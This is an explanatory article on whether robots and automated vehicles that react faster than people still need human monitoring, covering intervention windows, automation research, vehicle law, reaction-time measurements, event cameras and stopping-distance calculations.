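# Machines that react faster than people: what reaction speed changes about the oversight of robots and vehicles

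## The argument that fast machines need no human monitor

Oversight of a robot or an automated vehicle includes every way people limit, check, stop or correct it, whether before, during or after it operates. One way is live monitoring, in which a person watches the machine while it works and can step in. Safety drivers in test cars do this, as do motorists who watch the road while their cars steer themselves. Other forms of oversight don't require anyone to watch the machine, such as when an engineer caps the speed of a robot arm or an official withdraws a permit after a crash.

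Some machines now sense and respond faster than any person could, and some people infer that these machines need no human monitor. Motion-detecting hardware built by Shengbo Wang and colleagues outpaced human visual processing in most of the uses they tried, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). A popular version of the argument, in CleanTechnica's *Do Driverless Cars Need Drivers?* (2016), is that a person may take as long as seven seconds to assess a situation and react after a period of inactivity, while a driverless car brakes or swerves within a tiny fraction of a second. Proposals to replace traffic lights with time slots for each vehicle, such as the one in World Economic Forum's *Could communicating vehicles replace traffic lights?* (2016), would remove human drivers from the intersection. Every car there would have to be autonomous, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Scary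 Efficiency of Autonomous Intersections*.

*Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, Monash University's submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, makes a related but more radical argument. It holds that systems relying on human supervision are likely to be dangerous when ordinary people use them, and that the law should forbid manual driving once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do. By the same reasoning, selling driverless vehicles before then is unethical. This argument depends on comparing the risks of driverless vehicles and human drivers, while the argument from speed tries to reach a similar conclusion without that comparison.

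### The premises and the time available

Set out in steps, the argument from speed runs as follows.

1. A live monitor prevents harm only by noticing an error and acting before the harm occurs.
2. A fast machine acts in less time than a person needs to notice and act.
3. So a live monitor cannot prevent the harm that a fast machine's error would cause.
4. A safeguard that prevents no harm adds nothing, and the people who run the machine can remove it.

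The opening premise is close to a definition, if a little narrow, since a watcher who is too late for one accident may still stop the machine before the next. The difficulty lies in the words "acts in less time". How quickly a machine acts is one quantity. How quickly its mistake turns into harm is another, and it is this second quantity that decides whether a monitor is of any use. The intervention window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. A monitor can help only if

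**time to notice + time to decide and act < intervention window**

The machine's own reaction time does not appear in this condition. It may affect the window indirectly, for example if engineers let vehicles travel closer together because they react quickly. But a machine with very fast reactions can still make a mistake that unfolds slowly.

Suppose an automated car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves towards a cyclist in the next lane, hitting the cyclist half a second after the wheel first moves. If the person in the driver's seat needs one second to notice and another to decide and steer back, they cannot prevent the collision, however diligent they are.

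Suppose the same car stops on a level crossing because its software mistakes an open barrier for a closed one, and the next train is ten minutes away. The sensors still respond in milliseconds, but that doesn't help because the software detects nothing wrong. A person who needs one minute to notice the stopped car and two to get it moving has seven minutes to spare. A person who glances at the car only once every fifteen minutes may well look too late, because the time to notice includes the time spent looking at something else.

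Nuclear engineers already make this comparison. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, compares the time available with the time required. The time available comes from modelling the fault. The time required comes from task analysis, simulation or observation of the staff, and has to cover detecting the fault, diagnosing it, planning a response and completing it. For faults that develop in less than about thirty minutes, ONR expects protection to start automatically and work without human help. Most of those thirty minutes are an allowance for trained people at a purpose-built control desk to work out what has happened, since pressing the button takes seconds. The method also applies to cars and warehouse robots, though they need their own time limits, since ONR accepts that the thirty-minute figure may have limited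 value for simpler facilities with fewer kinds of fault.

The time available to operators also depends on when the count starts. ONR counts from the moment the operators learn that something needs doing, whereas the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that set off the fault. Suppose a fault demands action forty minutes after it begins, but no instrument shows it for the first fifteen. The operators have forty minutes on the European count and may act by hand, but only twenty-five on ONR's, so the protection should be automatic. The intervention window as defined above follows ONR's practice, because nobody can respond to a fault before there is any sign of it. An earlier alarm therefore widens the window. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises setting alarm levels so that operators can finish their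 response before the condition of the plant escalates.

### An older warning from the same fact

The observation that people are too slow for their machines is older than the driverless car. Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living things and machines, raised it as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that the slowness of human action may nullify our control of machines. He gave the example of an ordinary car, which may already have hit a wall by the time the driver has taken in the danger and braked. CleanTechnica uses this slowness to argue for handing over the driving, whereas it made Wiener worry about handing over anything that people could not later take back.

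Wiener also did not think an off switch would be enough. People with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet they cannot stand because they do not sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no timely information may not know until too late when to turn the machine off. Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In terms of the inequality, the owner had months to intervene but took longer than that to notice the problem. A monitor may be able to catch a slow error, but only if the monitor has the right information and knows what would count as an error.

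The Flash Crash of May 2010 left people more time to react than the wall example, but less than the bottle factory. American share averages dropped by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, in a chain reaction that investigators later blamed on computerised trading. In Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), the journalist Doug Hill recalled that reading about the crash made him think of Wiener's remark about the wall. A few minutes is plenty of time to press a button, but very little time to decide first whether falling prices are a malfunction or normal market behaviour.

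Wiener argues that when a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the data to intervene, people should be quite sure before starting it that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This requires human oversight at a stage where human slowness does little damage.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examined the work that automation leaves to people in settings such as chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge pointed out that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can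 judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called monitoring at a "meta-level". For example, somebody watching an automated car cannot verify each braking calculation, but can see that the car has circled the same block four times.

If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it is unclear why the human's opinion should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

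Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but the operator will not notice that the alarm itself has stopped working if the equipment has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to drivers, because the view through a windscreen is busier than a display on which almost nothing changes, although the concern about missing rare events still applies.

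Bainbridge also described two effects that make it harder for a person to intervene in time. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so no trend is visible until the process is beyond control, which leaves less time to respond. A person who has not been controlling the process also needs longer to decide, because they have no up-to-date picture of it. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who must take over suddenly has to act on very little information.

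The practical advice in the paper depends on how much time there is:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down.
- Where the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is usable.
- Where failures are somewhat faster, heavily practised responses may buy time, provided that operators train often on a realistic simulator.
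- Where failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot supply one, and the costs of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short review that reports no new experiment, but its rule for very fast failures still appears in ONR's guidance four decades later.

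### "Nobody can monitor this" and "nobody needs to"

Bainbridge accepts the premise of the argument from speed, that a person cannot catch an error that runs its course in half a second, but rejects the conclusion that nobody needs to monitor the machine because a person cannot.

Human reaction time is evidence about whether a person can monitor a machine, but not about whether the machine needs monitoring. Reaction tests and studies of attention help show whether a person can respond in the time available. A machine needs no monitor only if its harmful errors are rare enough to accept, or if something other than a human monitor catches them. The evidence for that comes from crash records, fault analysis and testing. When a reactor fault can develop in seconds, too fast for any operator, engineers fit automatic protection rather than conclude that the reactor is safe. British nuclear sites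 must also meet a licence condition, which ONR cites in the same guide, that only suitably qualified people control and supervise operations affecting safety. Those people may start safety systems by hand, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct automatic action.

A machine may also need no human monitor for reasons unrelated to its speed. A passenger lift moves slowly enough for an attendant to watch every journey, but most buildings have no attendant and rely on door interlocks, brakes and periodic inspection.

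The fact that people react too slowly to stop some errors shows that a monitor is unnecessary only if the machine makes few harmful errors that a person would have time to correct, or if other safeguards deal with those errors at least as well as a person would. This may be true of some machines. If nearly all of a system's serious mistakes unfold in under a second, a human monitor adds expense and prevents very little harm, and may do harm if managers rely on the monitor and neglect automatic protection. If a fair share of the mistakes leave a person time to act, as with the car on the level crossing, removing the monitor takes away a working safeguard unless another replaces it. Which case applies depends on the machine, where it operates and how fast it travels.

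### Who has to watch

The law already distinguishes between road vehicle systems by whether a person must watch the road. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver keeps watching and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and nobody has to watch the road while it is driving.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A driver whose hands are off the wheel but who must watch the road is plainly such a monitor, which is why the law firm Slaughter and May advised in *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* that "hands off, eyes on" features should not pass the test for self-driving. A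 dispatcher who follows vehicles on a map to send them to passengers does not seem to count as a monitor in this sense.

A person in the driver's seat may still have a role while an automated system drives. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, this person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, responsibility for the vehicle's behaviour passes to a company or other body named in the authorisation, though the full authorisation scheme has yet to begin. Swiss drivers who switch on an approved motorway system need not watch the road continuously, but must be ready to resume driving when the system signals a takeover, the return of control to a person. If a vehicle has no driver, a remote assistant may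 send it information or advice while it continues to drive itself.

International rules now make a similar distinction. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved a framework that covers automated driving systems but not assisted ones, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. An automated system handles all driving tasks and must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor and report on how their vehicles perform after sale, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These forms of oversight do not require a person to watch each journey. The binding version is not yet final. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted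 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

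## How long people and machines take to see and respond

Whether a person or a machine can act within the intervention window depends on how long each takes to notice a hazard, choose a response and carry it out. Researchers have measured these times in drivers and in robots, but they start and stop timing at different points, so their figures often aren't comparable.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If a person is driving, light from the pedestrian reaches the driver's eyes, the brain recognises the pedestrian, the driver decides to brake, and a foot moves from the accelerator to the brake pedal. If an automated system is driving, a camera captures images and sends them to a computer. Software detects the pedestrian, tracks the movement over several images and plans a response, and the brakes carry it out. In both cases, the reaction time runs from the moment the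 pedestrian becomes visible to the first movement of the brake. Each stage adds a delay, or latency.

### Human reaction times

People often confuse three figures for human speed: about 0.15 seconds, about 0.2 seconds, and the 0.7 to 1.5 seconds drivers typically take to brake.

In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked people to release a button if they saw an animal. Scalp electrodes showed that brain activity for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds (0.15 seconds) after a picture appeared. People typically took about 445 milliseconds to release the button, so most of their response time came after the brain had begun to tell the pictures apart.

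The 0.2-second figure is for a simple laboratory response, such as pressing a button as soon as anything appears. David Woods and colleagues tested 1,469 people for *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time* (2015) and measured an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the equipment's delay. These people were faster than Thorpe's participants because they knew what was coming, did not have to recognise anything and had only one possible response.

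A driver who meets an unexpected hazard has to recognise it, choose between braking and steering, and then move a foot. In *Drivers' Brake Reaction Times* (1971), Gunnar Johansson and Kåre Rumar told 321 drivers to brake when they heard a signal, and measured a median reaction time of 0.66 seconds. They also tested five drivers with and without forewarning. Surprise lengthened the reaction by a factor of about 1.35, which gave an estimate of 0.9 seconds for an unprepared driver. Five people are too few to make that estimate precise. The true figure for a visible hazard may well be longer, because a driver who brakes at a known signal does not have to identify a hazard first.

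For *Perception-Response Time to Unexpected Roadway Hazards* (1986), Paul Olson and Michael Sivak put a piece of foam rubber in the lane just beyond the crest of a hill, where 64 drivers came upon it without warning. About 95 per cent responded within 1.6 seconds, and the older drivers were about as quick as the younger ones.

Marc Green reviewed studies of drivers' reaction times when braking in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) and concluded that expectation affects them most. Drivers who know that they will have to brake take 0.7 to 0.75 seconds to react. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as someone stepping out from the side. Green estimates that in the quickest reactions, seeing, recognising and deciding take about 0.5 seconds and moving the foot takes 0.2 seconds.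 For a surprise, the mental stages take about 1.2 seconds and the foot movement takes 0.3 seconds.

Such averages may not describe real emergencies. Gustav Markkula and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in everyday traffic for *A Farewell to Brake Reaction Times?* (2016). How soon drivers braked depended heavily on urgency, measured by how quickly the vehicle ahead appeared to grow in the driver's view. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after that growth reached a certain rate, and sooner in the most urgent cases. A driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the brake lights ahead come on may not be slow, because there may have been no need to brake hard for the first half-second or more.

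All of these drivers already had control of the car. Somebody who must first take back control from an automated system generally needs longer.

### The stages of a machine's response

Measurements for machines come from different kinds of vehicles. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) gives the frame rates of the cameras in driver assistance systems. In *Towards Low-Latency High-Bandwidth Control of Quadrotors using Event Cameras*, Sugimoto Dimitrova, Gehrig and colleagues (2019) timed a two-rotor craft, mounted on a stand, as it tilted to follow a line on a disk. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) flew a four-rotor drone that used radar to dodge balls. In *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation*, Shou, Ren and colleagues (2026) steered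 a drone around a fixed obstacle with an event camera. Each pixel in an event camera signals a change in brightness when it happens.

| Stage | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 22 to 33 ms between pictures | Gehrig and Scaramuzza |
| Readout and transfer to the computer | Under 5 ms | Sugimoto Dimitrova and colleagues |
| Detection, including calculation of a command | About 14 ms for each radar scan | Mandaokar and Rinner |
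| Tracking, until the software triggers a response | 61 ms (median) | Mandaokar and Rinner |
| Planning | 5 to 67 ms between commands | Mandaokar and Rinner; Shou and colleagues |
| Actuation: delivering the motor command | Under 0.5 ms | Sugimoto Dimitrova and colleagues |
| Actuation: moving out of the way | 330 ms | Mandaokar and Rinner |

The rows describe different machines, so adding them up does not give the reaction time of any one machine. But the computing stages of these small craft take milliseconds or tens of milliseconds, while the mental stages of a surprised driver take more than a second.

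An ordinary camera adds a delay because it takes pictures at fixed intervals. If a pedestrian appears just after one picture, the software can't detect them until the next. Gehrig and Scaramuzza call this gap the blind time. *Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction* (Alberico, Cannici and colleagues, 2025) puts the worst-case wait at 66 milliseconds for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, which is two full intervals. Engineers can shorten the wait by taking more pictures per second, but this gives the computer more data to process. Driverless cars already collect up to 11 terabytes an hour, according to Gehrig and Scaramuzza.

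### How an event camera works

An event camera avoids this trade-off because it takes no pictures at all. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, explain that each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at the moment it last sent a signal, then compares the current brightness with that stored value. Once the difference reaches a set threshold, the pixel sends an "event" containing its position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. It then stores the new value and starts again. An event therefore occurs when

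**L(now) − L(at the last event) = ±C**

where L is the logarithm of the brightness and C is the threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a rise of 20 per cent. A pixel that last sent an event at a brightness of 100 sends another at 120 and the next at 144. A pixel whose brightness does not change sends nothing, apart from occasional noise.

An event camera signals a change in brightness after about 10 microseconds on a laboratory bench and in under a millisecond in practical use. Fast motion does not blur. Gallego and colleagues give the sensor's brightness range as 140 decibels (about ten million to one), compared with 60 decibels (a thousand to one) for a standard camera.

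Event cameras also have limits that matter for safety:

- In dim light the pixels respond more slowly. In one measurement, cutting the light by a factor of 1,000 reduced the fastest flicker that a pixel could follow from about 3,000 cycles a second to 300.
- All the pixels share one output channel. When too many of them send events at once, the channel saturates and the recorded times become unreliable.
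- A low threshold picks up faint changes but also produces a storm of false events.
- A still scene produces almost no data. If a car is waiting at a crossing and a child is standing motionless in front of it, the event camera has very little to report.

When the car is moving, every edge in the scene crosses the sensor and sets off events, so software has to separate the events caused by a moving pedestrian from those caused by the car's own motion. *Event-based Vision, Event Cameras, Event Camera SLAM*, a list of results from the University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group, includes a 2026 program that does this 173 times a second. Each pass takes nearly 6 milliseconds, which is several times the sensor's delay.

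### Event cameras for road vehicles

Ordinary cameras show still objects and event cameras show sudden changes, so Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined the two. Their ordinary camera takes 20 pictures a second. One neural network extracts features from each picture and passes them to a second network, which updates its detections as events arrive during the 50 milliseconds before the next picture. To save computing, the second network recalculates only what a new event affects.

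The test used recorded driving scenes and scored the system by mean average precision, a scale up to 100 that measures how accurately a detector finds and locates objects. With pictures alone and the assumption that objects stayed where they last appeared, the score fell by 10.8 points over the 50 milliseconds. Assuming instead that objects kept moving in a straight line reduced the loss to 6.4 points. With events added to the pictures, the score ended 0.7 points higher than it began. The combination matched the latency of a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second while producing only as much data as one taking 45.

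The University of Zurich's announcement, *Two Cameras Plus AI*, stresses that the system can detect cars and pedestrians that enter the view between two pictures. Gehrig and Scaramuzza left such objects out of their test of accuracy between pictures and illustrate them with individual scenes instead. The test measured only detection, so it cannot show how much sooner a car would have braked.

Hardware has since made the calculation much faster. In 2026 Adrian Kneip and colleagues built a chip called ETHEREAL that runs the event network in 25.6 microseconds per event, according to the Robotics and Perception Group. But a single event shows only that one point became lighter or darker. Recognising a pedestrian takes many events, so the total time also depends on how quickly those events occur.

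*Prepare for Warp Speed* (Ramanathan, Milford and Fischer, 2025) cuts the waiting time for a different task, recognising a place that a robot has visited before. Earlier programs gathered events for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, but the new one needs less than one millisecond. On an 8-kilometre drive around Brisbane, it picked the right place nearly six times as often as existing methods limited to such short samples. The researchers also recorded the time between correct matches, which is a useful measure because a fast but wrong match doesn't help a robot work out where it is.

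### Robots that react faster than people

The figures for chips and cameras cover only part of a reaction. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that its table tennis robot, Ace, has an end-to-end latency of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Nine ordinary cameras track the ball 200 times a second with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and three event-camera systems measure its spin.

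Ace played five elite and two professional players under official rules in April 2025, and has beaten players of both kinds. It reacts 200 milliseconds faster than people, but its chief scientist, Peter Stone, says that some people are still better. The robot learned its strokes in simulation, and it sometimes returns extreme smashes too far because the simulated physics does not quite match that of the real table. People can also make up for slower reactions by reading the opponent's swing before the ball leaves the racket.

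Alberico and colleagues tracked table tennis balls with an event camera mounted on a pair of glasses. Detecting the ball took 1.5 milliseconds of computing, and the worst-case total delay was 4.5 milliseconds under ideal conditions. The method relies on the player watching the ball. An eye tracker follows the player's gaze, and the software processes only the events near the point where the player is looking, which cut the computing delay by a factor of almost 11.

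Drones have reached similar reaction speeds. *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier obstacle-avoiding system whose whole control loop took 3.5 milliseconds. The paper's own drone flew among real obstacles at up to 9.8 metres per second with a single event camera and an onboard computer. It received its position from an external system, which a drone on a rescue mission would not have. In simulated forests, the software flew more than 40 metres in the required direction without crashing in 90 to 100 per cent of flights when it had this information, but in only half of flights with onboard inputs alone.

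### How sensing delay limits safe speed

In *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019), Davide Falanga and colleagues at the University of Zurich worked out how much a faster sensor helps. They considered a robot that flies towards a fixed obstacle and cannot slow down, so it has to move sideways before it hits. Its highest safe speed depends on how far it can see, how long it takes to perceive the obstacle, and how hard it can accelerate.

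The formula follows from two times. A robot flying at speed v that detects an obstacle at range R arrives after R/v seconds. Within that time it must first perceive the obstacle, which takes t seconds, and then move sideways by a distance d. The quickest way to move a distance d and come to rest is to accelerate for the first half and brake for the second. At an acceleration of a, this takes 2√(d/a) seconds. Setting the time available equal to the time needed gives

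**v = R / (t + 2√(d/a))**

Mandaokar and Rinner apply this formula to a drone that sees 2 metres ahead, needs to move 0.8 metres sideways and can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared. With a single ordinary camera, which has a latency of 26 milliseconds, the limit is 3.38 metres per second. A pair of cameras with a latency of 17 milliseconds raises it to 3.43, and an event camera with a latency of 7 milliseconds raises it to 3.49. Even a sensor with no delay would allow only 3.54, because the sideways movement itself takes 0.57 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, about a person's reaction time in a simple laboratory test, the limit would still be 2.61.

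Seeing further helps much more, since doubling the range to 4 metres also doubles the speed limit. A more agile drone also gains more from a fast sensor, because the delay makes up a larger share of its total time. At an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared, replacing the single camera with the event camera raises the limit by 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the drone above. The trade website DroneBelow (2019) reported the same pattern from the Zurich work, with the type of sensor making little difference to a slow drone and more to a fast one.

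Later researchers found that the formula is somewhat optimistic. A four-rotor drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time for that rotation and for processing. Mandaokar and Rinner point out that, under the original formula, the drone finishes its sidestep just as it reaches the obstacle, when it may already have come too close. If the drone must keep its full clearance throughout, the speed limit with their radar's latency drops from 3.44 to about 2.9 metres per second, a bigger change than any of the sensor swaps produces. If the obstacle is flying towards the drone, its speed must also be subtracted from the limit.

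Their flights support the emphasis on range and agility. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and in all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, with the ball approaching at up to 14.6 metres per second. At that speed the ball travels 0.2 metres while the computer processes a radar scan and 0.9 metres while the software tracks it and waits for the trigger. It travels another 4.8 metres while the drone gets out of the way.

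Range matters even more for larger aircraft. The system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) detects other aircraft with cameras and can track one reliably only once it covers at least 14 pixels in the image. A six-rotor drone reaches that size at 287 metres, and a larger aircraft that takes off vertically reaches it at 525 metres. Head-on, these ranges leave about 14 seconds to respond to the drone and 13 to respond to the larger aircraft, which approaches twice as fast. Cutting 20 milliseconds from the camera's delay would hardly matter here, but a sharper lens that made aircraft cover 14 pixels sooner could add seconds.

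### The motion-detecting chip of February 2026

Hardware built by Shengbo Wang and colleagues shortens the detection stage. Its array of artificial synaptic transistors responds to changes in brightness and marks the regions where something is moving, but the chip does not identify what is moving or decide how to respond. Conventional vision algorithms then analyse only the marked regions, according to Nature Asia.

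Each transistor responds in 100 microseconds, but the whole system takes about 150 milliseconds to process visual data, roughly 1,500 times as long, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Neuromorphic Hardware Enables Ultrafast Visual Perception Surpassing Human Capabilities* (2026). A car at 80 kilometres per hour moves about 2 millimetres during the transistor's response and 3.3 metres during the system's. The paper's claim to surpass human speed presumably relies on a figure for human visual processing, since 150 milliseconds is close to what Thorpe and colleagues measured.

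The university also says that the system could shorten braking distance by 4.4 metres at 80 kilometres per hour. Detecting a hazard sooner only shortens the distance travelled before the brakes come on, so this saving corresponds to 0.2 seconds. If the new system takes 0.15 seconds, the older one would have taken 0.35, making the new one a little over twice as fast. Both announcements report a speed-up of about four times, however, so the figures probably come from different tests.

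City University of Hong Kong reports that the transistors last for more than 8,000 cycles. If each change in brightness counts as a cycle, a transistor that registers ten changes a second would pass 8,000 in under 15 minutes. A car would need parts known to last far longer. According to Nature Asia, the system also needs testing in a wider range of environments.

Press coverage made the comparison with people more confusing. According to The Star's *Chinese scientists help create a 'machine eye'*, an automated vehicle takes half a second to respond to a hazard while the human brain needs 0.15 seconds, so a vehicle at 80 kilometres per hour travels another 13 metres before stopping. The 13 metres is wrong, because a car at that speed covers 11 metres in half a second and only 8 metres in 0.35 seconds, the difference between the two response times. The car also covers this distance before it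 starts to brake, and then needs more road to stop.

More importantly, the two times measure different things. The car's half-second is the time it takes to respond to a hazard, whereas the 0.15 seconds covers only a person's visual processing, not deciding to brake or moving a foot. By Green's estimates, a driver at 80 kilometres per hour travels about 16 metres before braking for an expected hazard and 33 metres for a surprise. If the half-second figure is right, the car already reacts sooner than most drivers, so it does not have the slower reaction that the chip is supposed to correct.

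### Delays that a faster sensor leaves in place

A faster sensor shortens exposure and sometimes readout. One that filters out static regions, like Wang's, also speeds up detection because the software has less to process. Tracking, planning and actuation take as long as before unless engineers speed them up separately.

The benefit of faster perception depends on how much of the total delay comes from perception. In a driverless electric racing car, visual perception accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the delay from sensing to control, according to *Accurate Low Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing*. Even if perception took no time, just over 40 per cent of the delay would remain, so the car could respond at most two and a half times as fast.

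The sources of some delays are also hard to find. Sugimoto Dimitrova and colleagues expected vision to add about 5 milliseconds to the response of their two-rotor craft, but they measured 12 and could not explain the difference. The complete loop took 13.8 milliseconds, and it still took 5.9 milliseconds when they replaced the camera with a sensor that read the craft's angle directly.

Communication between components can also limit how fast a machine reacts. The drone in *All Eyes, no IMU* (2025) used an event camera to work out which way up it was. Its software could do this 1,000 times a second, but links between the onboard parts limited it to 500 times a second in real flights, or 200 when the drone was also recording data. Self-driving cars typically update their view of the road only about 30 times a second, according to *High-efficiency sparse convolution operator for event-based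 cameras*. Even if such a car had a sensor that responded in microseconds, the sensor's data could wait up to 33 milliseconds for the next update.

Shou and colleagues tested a drone with an event camera that has a latency of under a millisecond, but the drone's software collects events for 67 milliseconds before issuing each command, which allows 15 commands a second. If an obstacle appears at the start of one of these periods, the drone can't respond until the end of it, just as with an ordinary camera taking 15 pictures a second. The drone still avoided a single fixed obstacle in 10 of 11 indoor flights. The event camera was useful mainly because its images do not blur and it worked in light as dim as 5.8 lux, where ordinary cameras typically fail.

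## What a shorter reaction time changes: distance, speed and crashes

A car that reacts sooner still needs room to stop. During the reaction time t it carries on at its old speed v and covers vt metres. Suppose that the brakes then take away a metres per second of speed every second. The car needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of half v, so it covers another v²/2a metres. Adding the two parts gives

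**stopping distance = vt + v²/2a**

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) needs 25 metres to stop once the brakes are on, if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, Green's estimate for a surprise, travels 30 metres before braking and stops after 55. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops after 29 metres, and one that reacts in 0.02 seconds stops after 25.4. Replacing the driver with the slower machine shortens the stopping distance by 26 metres, but making the machine ten times faster shortens it by only another 3.6.

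Whether those metres prevent a crash depends on how far away the obstacle is. If a fallen tree blocks the road 29 metres ahead, the 0.2-second machine stops just in time, while the driver hits the tree at the full 72 kilometres per hour, before touching the brake. If the tree is 24 metres ahead, all three cars hit it, the 0.2-second machine at 32 kilometres per hour and the 0.02-second machine at 17. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so a delay that barely changes the stopping distance can make an impact much worse.

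Speed and grip usually affect stopping distance more than reaction time does. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the reaction but quadruples the braking distance. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 54 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, about as much as the surprised driver needs on a dry road.

The same formula shows when braking can prevent a collision at all. If an obstacle appears T seconds of travel ahead, the car has vT metres left, and it can stop in time only if

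**v ≤ 2a(T − t)**

With no reaction delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop before hitting a stationary object half a second ahead only if it is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour) or less. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models, includes many cases above that speed. It inserts objects into the paths of cars in two collections of driving scenes. When the object was half a second ahead, 22 per cent of collisions in one collection and 28 per cent in the other were unavoidable even with immediate braking at up to 8 m/s². At longer warning times, all collisions were avoidable.

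### How closely one car can follow another

A car can follow another at less than its full stopping distance, because the car in front also needs some road to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much less as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. They pointed out that it is impossible to guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if another swerves into it. Their rules are therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others.

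For two cars in one lane, the rule assumes the worst. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time, and then brakes only moderately. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a mathematical check of the rules, describes a gap as safe if the rear car still comes to a full stop before the point where the front car stops. The smallest such gap is

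**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B**

where

- d is the gap between the cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number;
- v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car;
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the reaction time of the rear car;
- a is the hardest that the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- B is the hardest that the front car might brake.

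The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and that a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| Reaction time of rear car | Distance before braking | Rear car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
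| 1.5 s | 32.3 m | 66.1 m | 25 m | 73 m |
| 0.2 s | 4.0 m | 52.0 m | 25 m | 31 m |
| 0.02 s | 0.4 m | 50.2 m | 25 m | 26 m |

The slow driver's braking distance is longer because the car may have sped up to 23 metres per second before the brakes came on.

Replacing the driver with the 0.2-second machine shortens the gap by 42 metres, and making that machine react ten times faster shortens it by about 5 more. Each tenth of a second saved shortens the gap by 3 metres or slightly more in both cases, but the 0.2-second machine has only two tenths left to save. Even an instant reaction would leave a gap of 25 metres, because the rule assumes that the rear car needs 50 metres to brake and the front car only 25.

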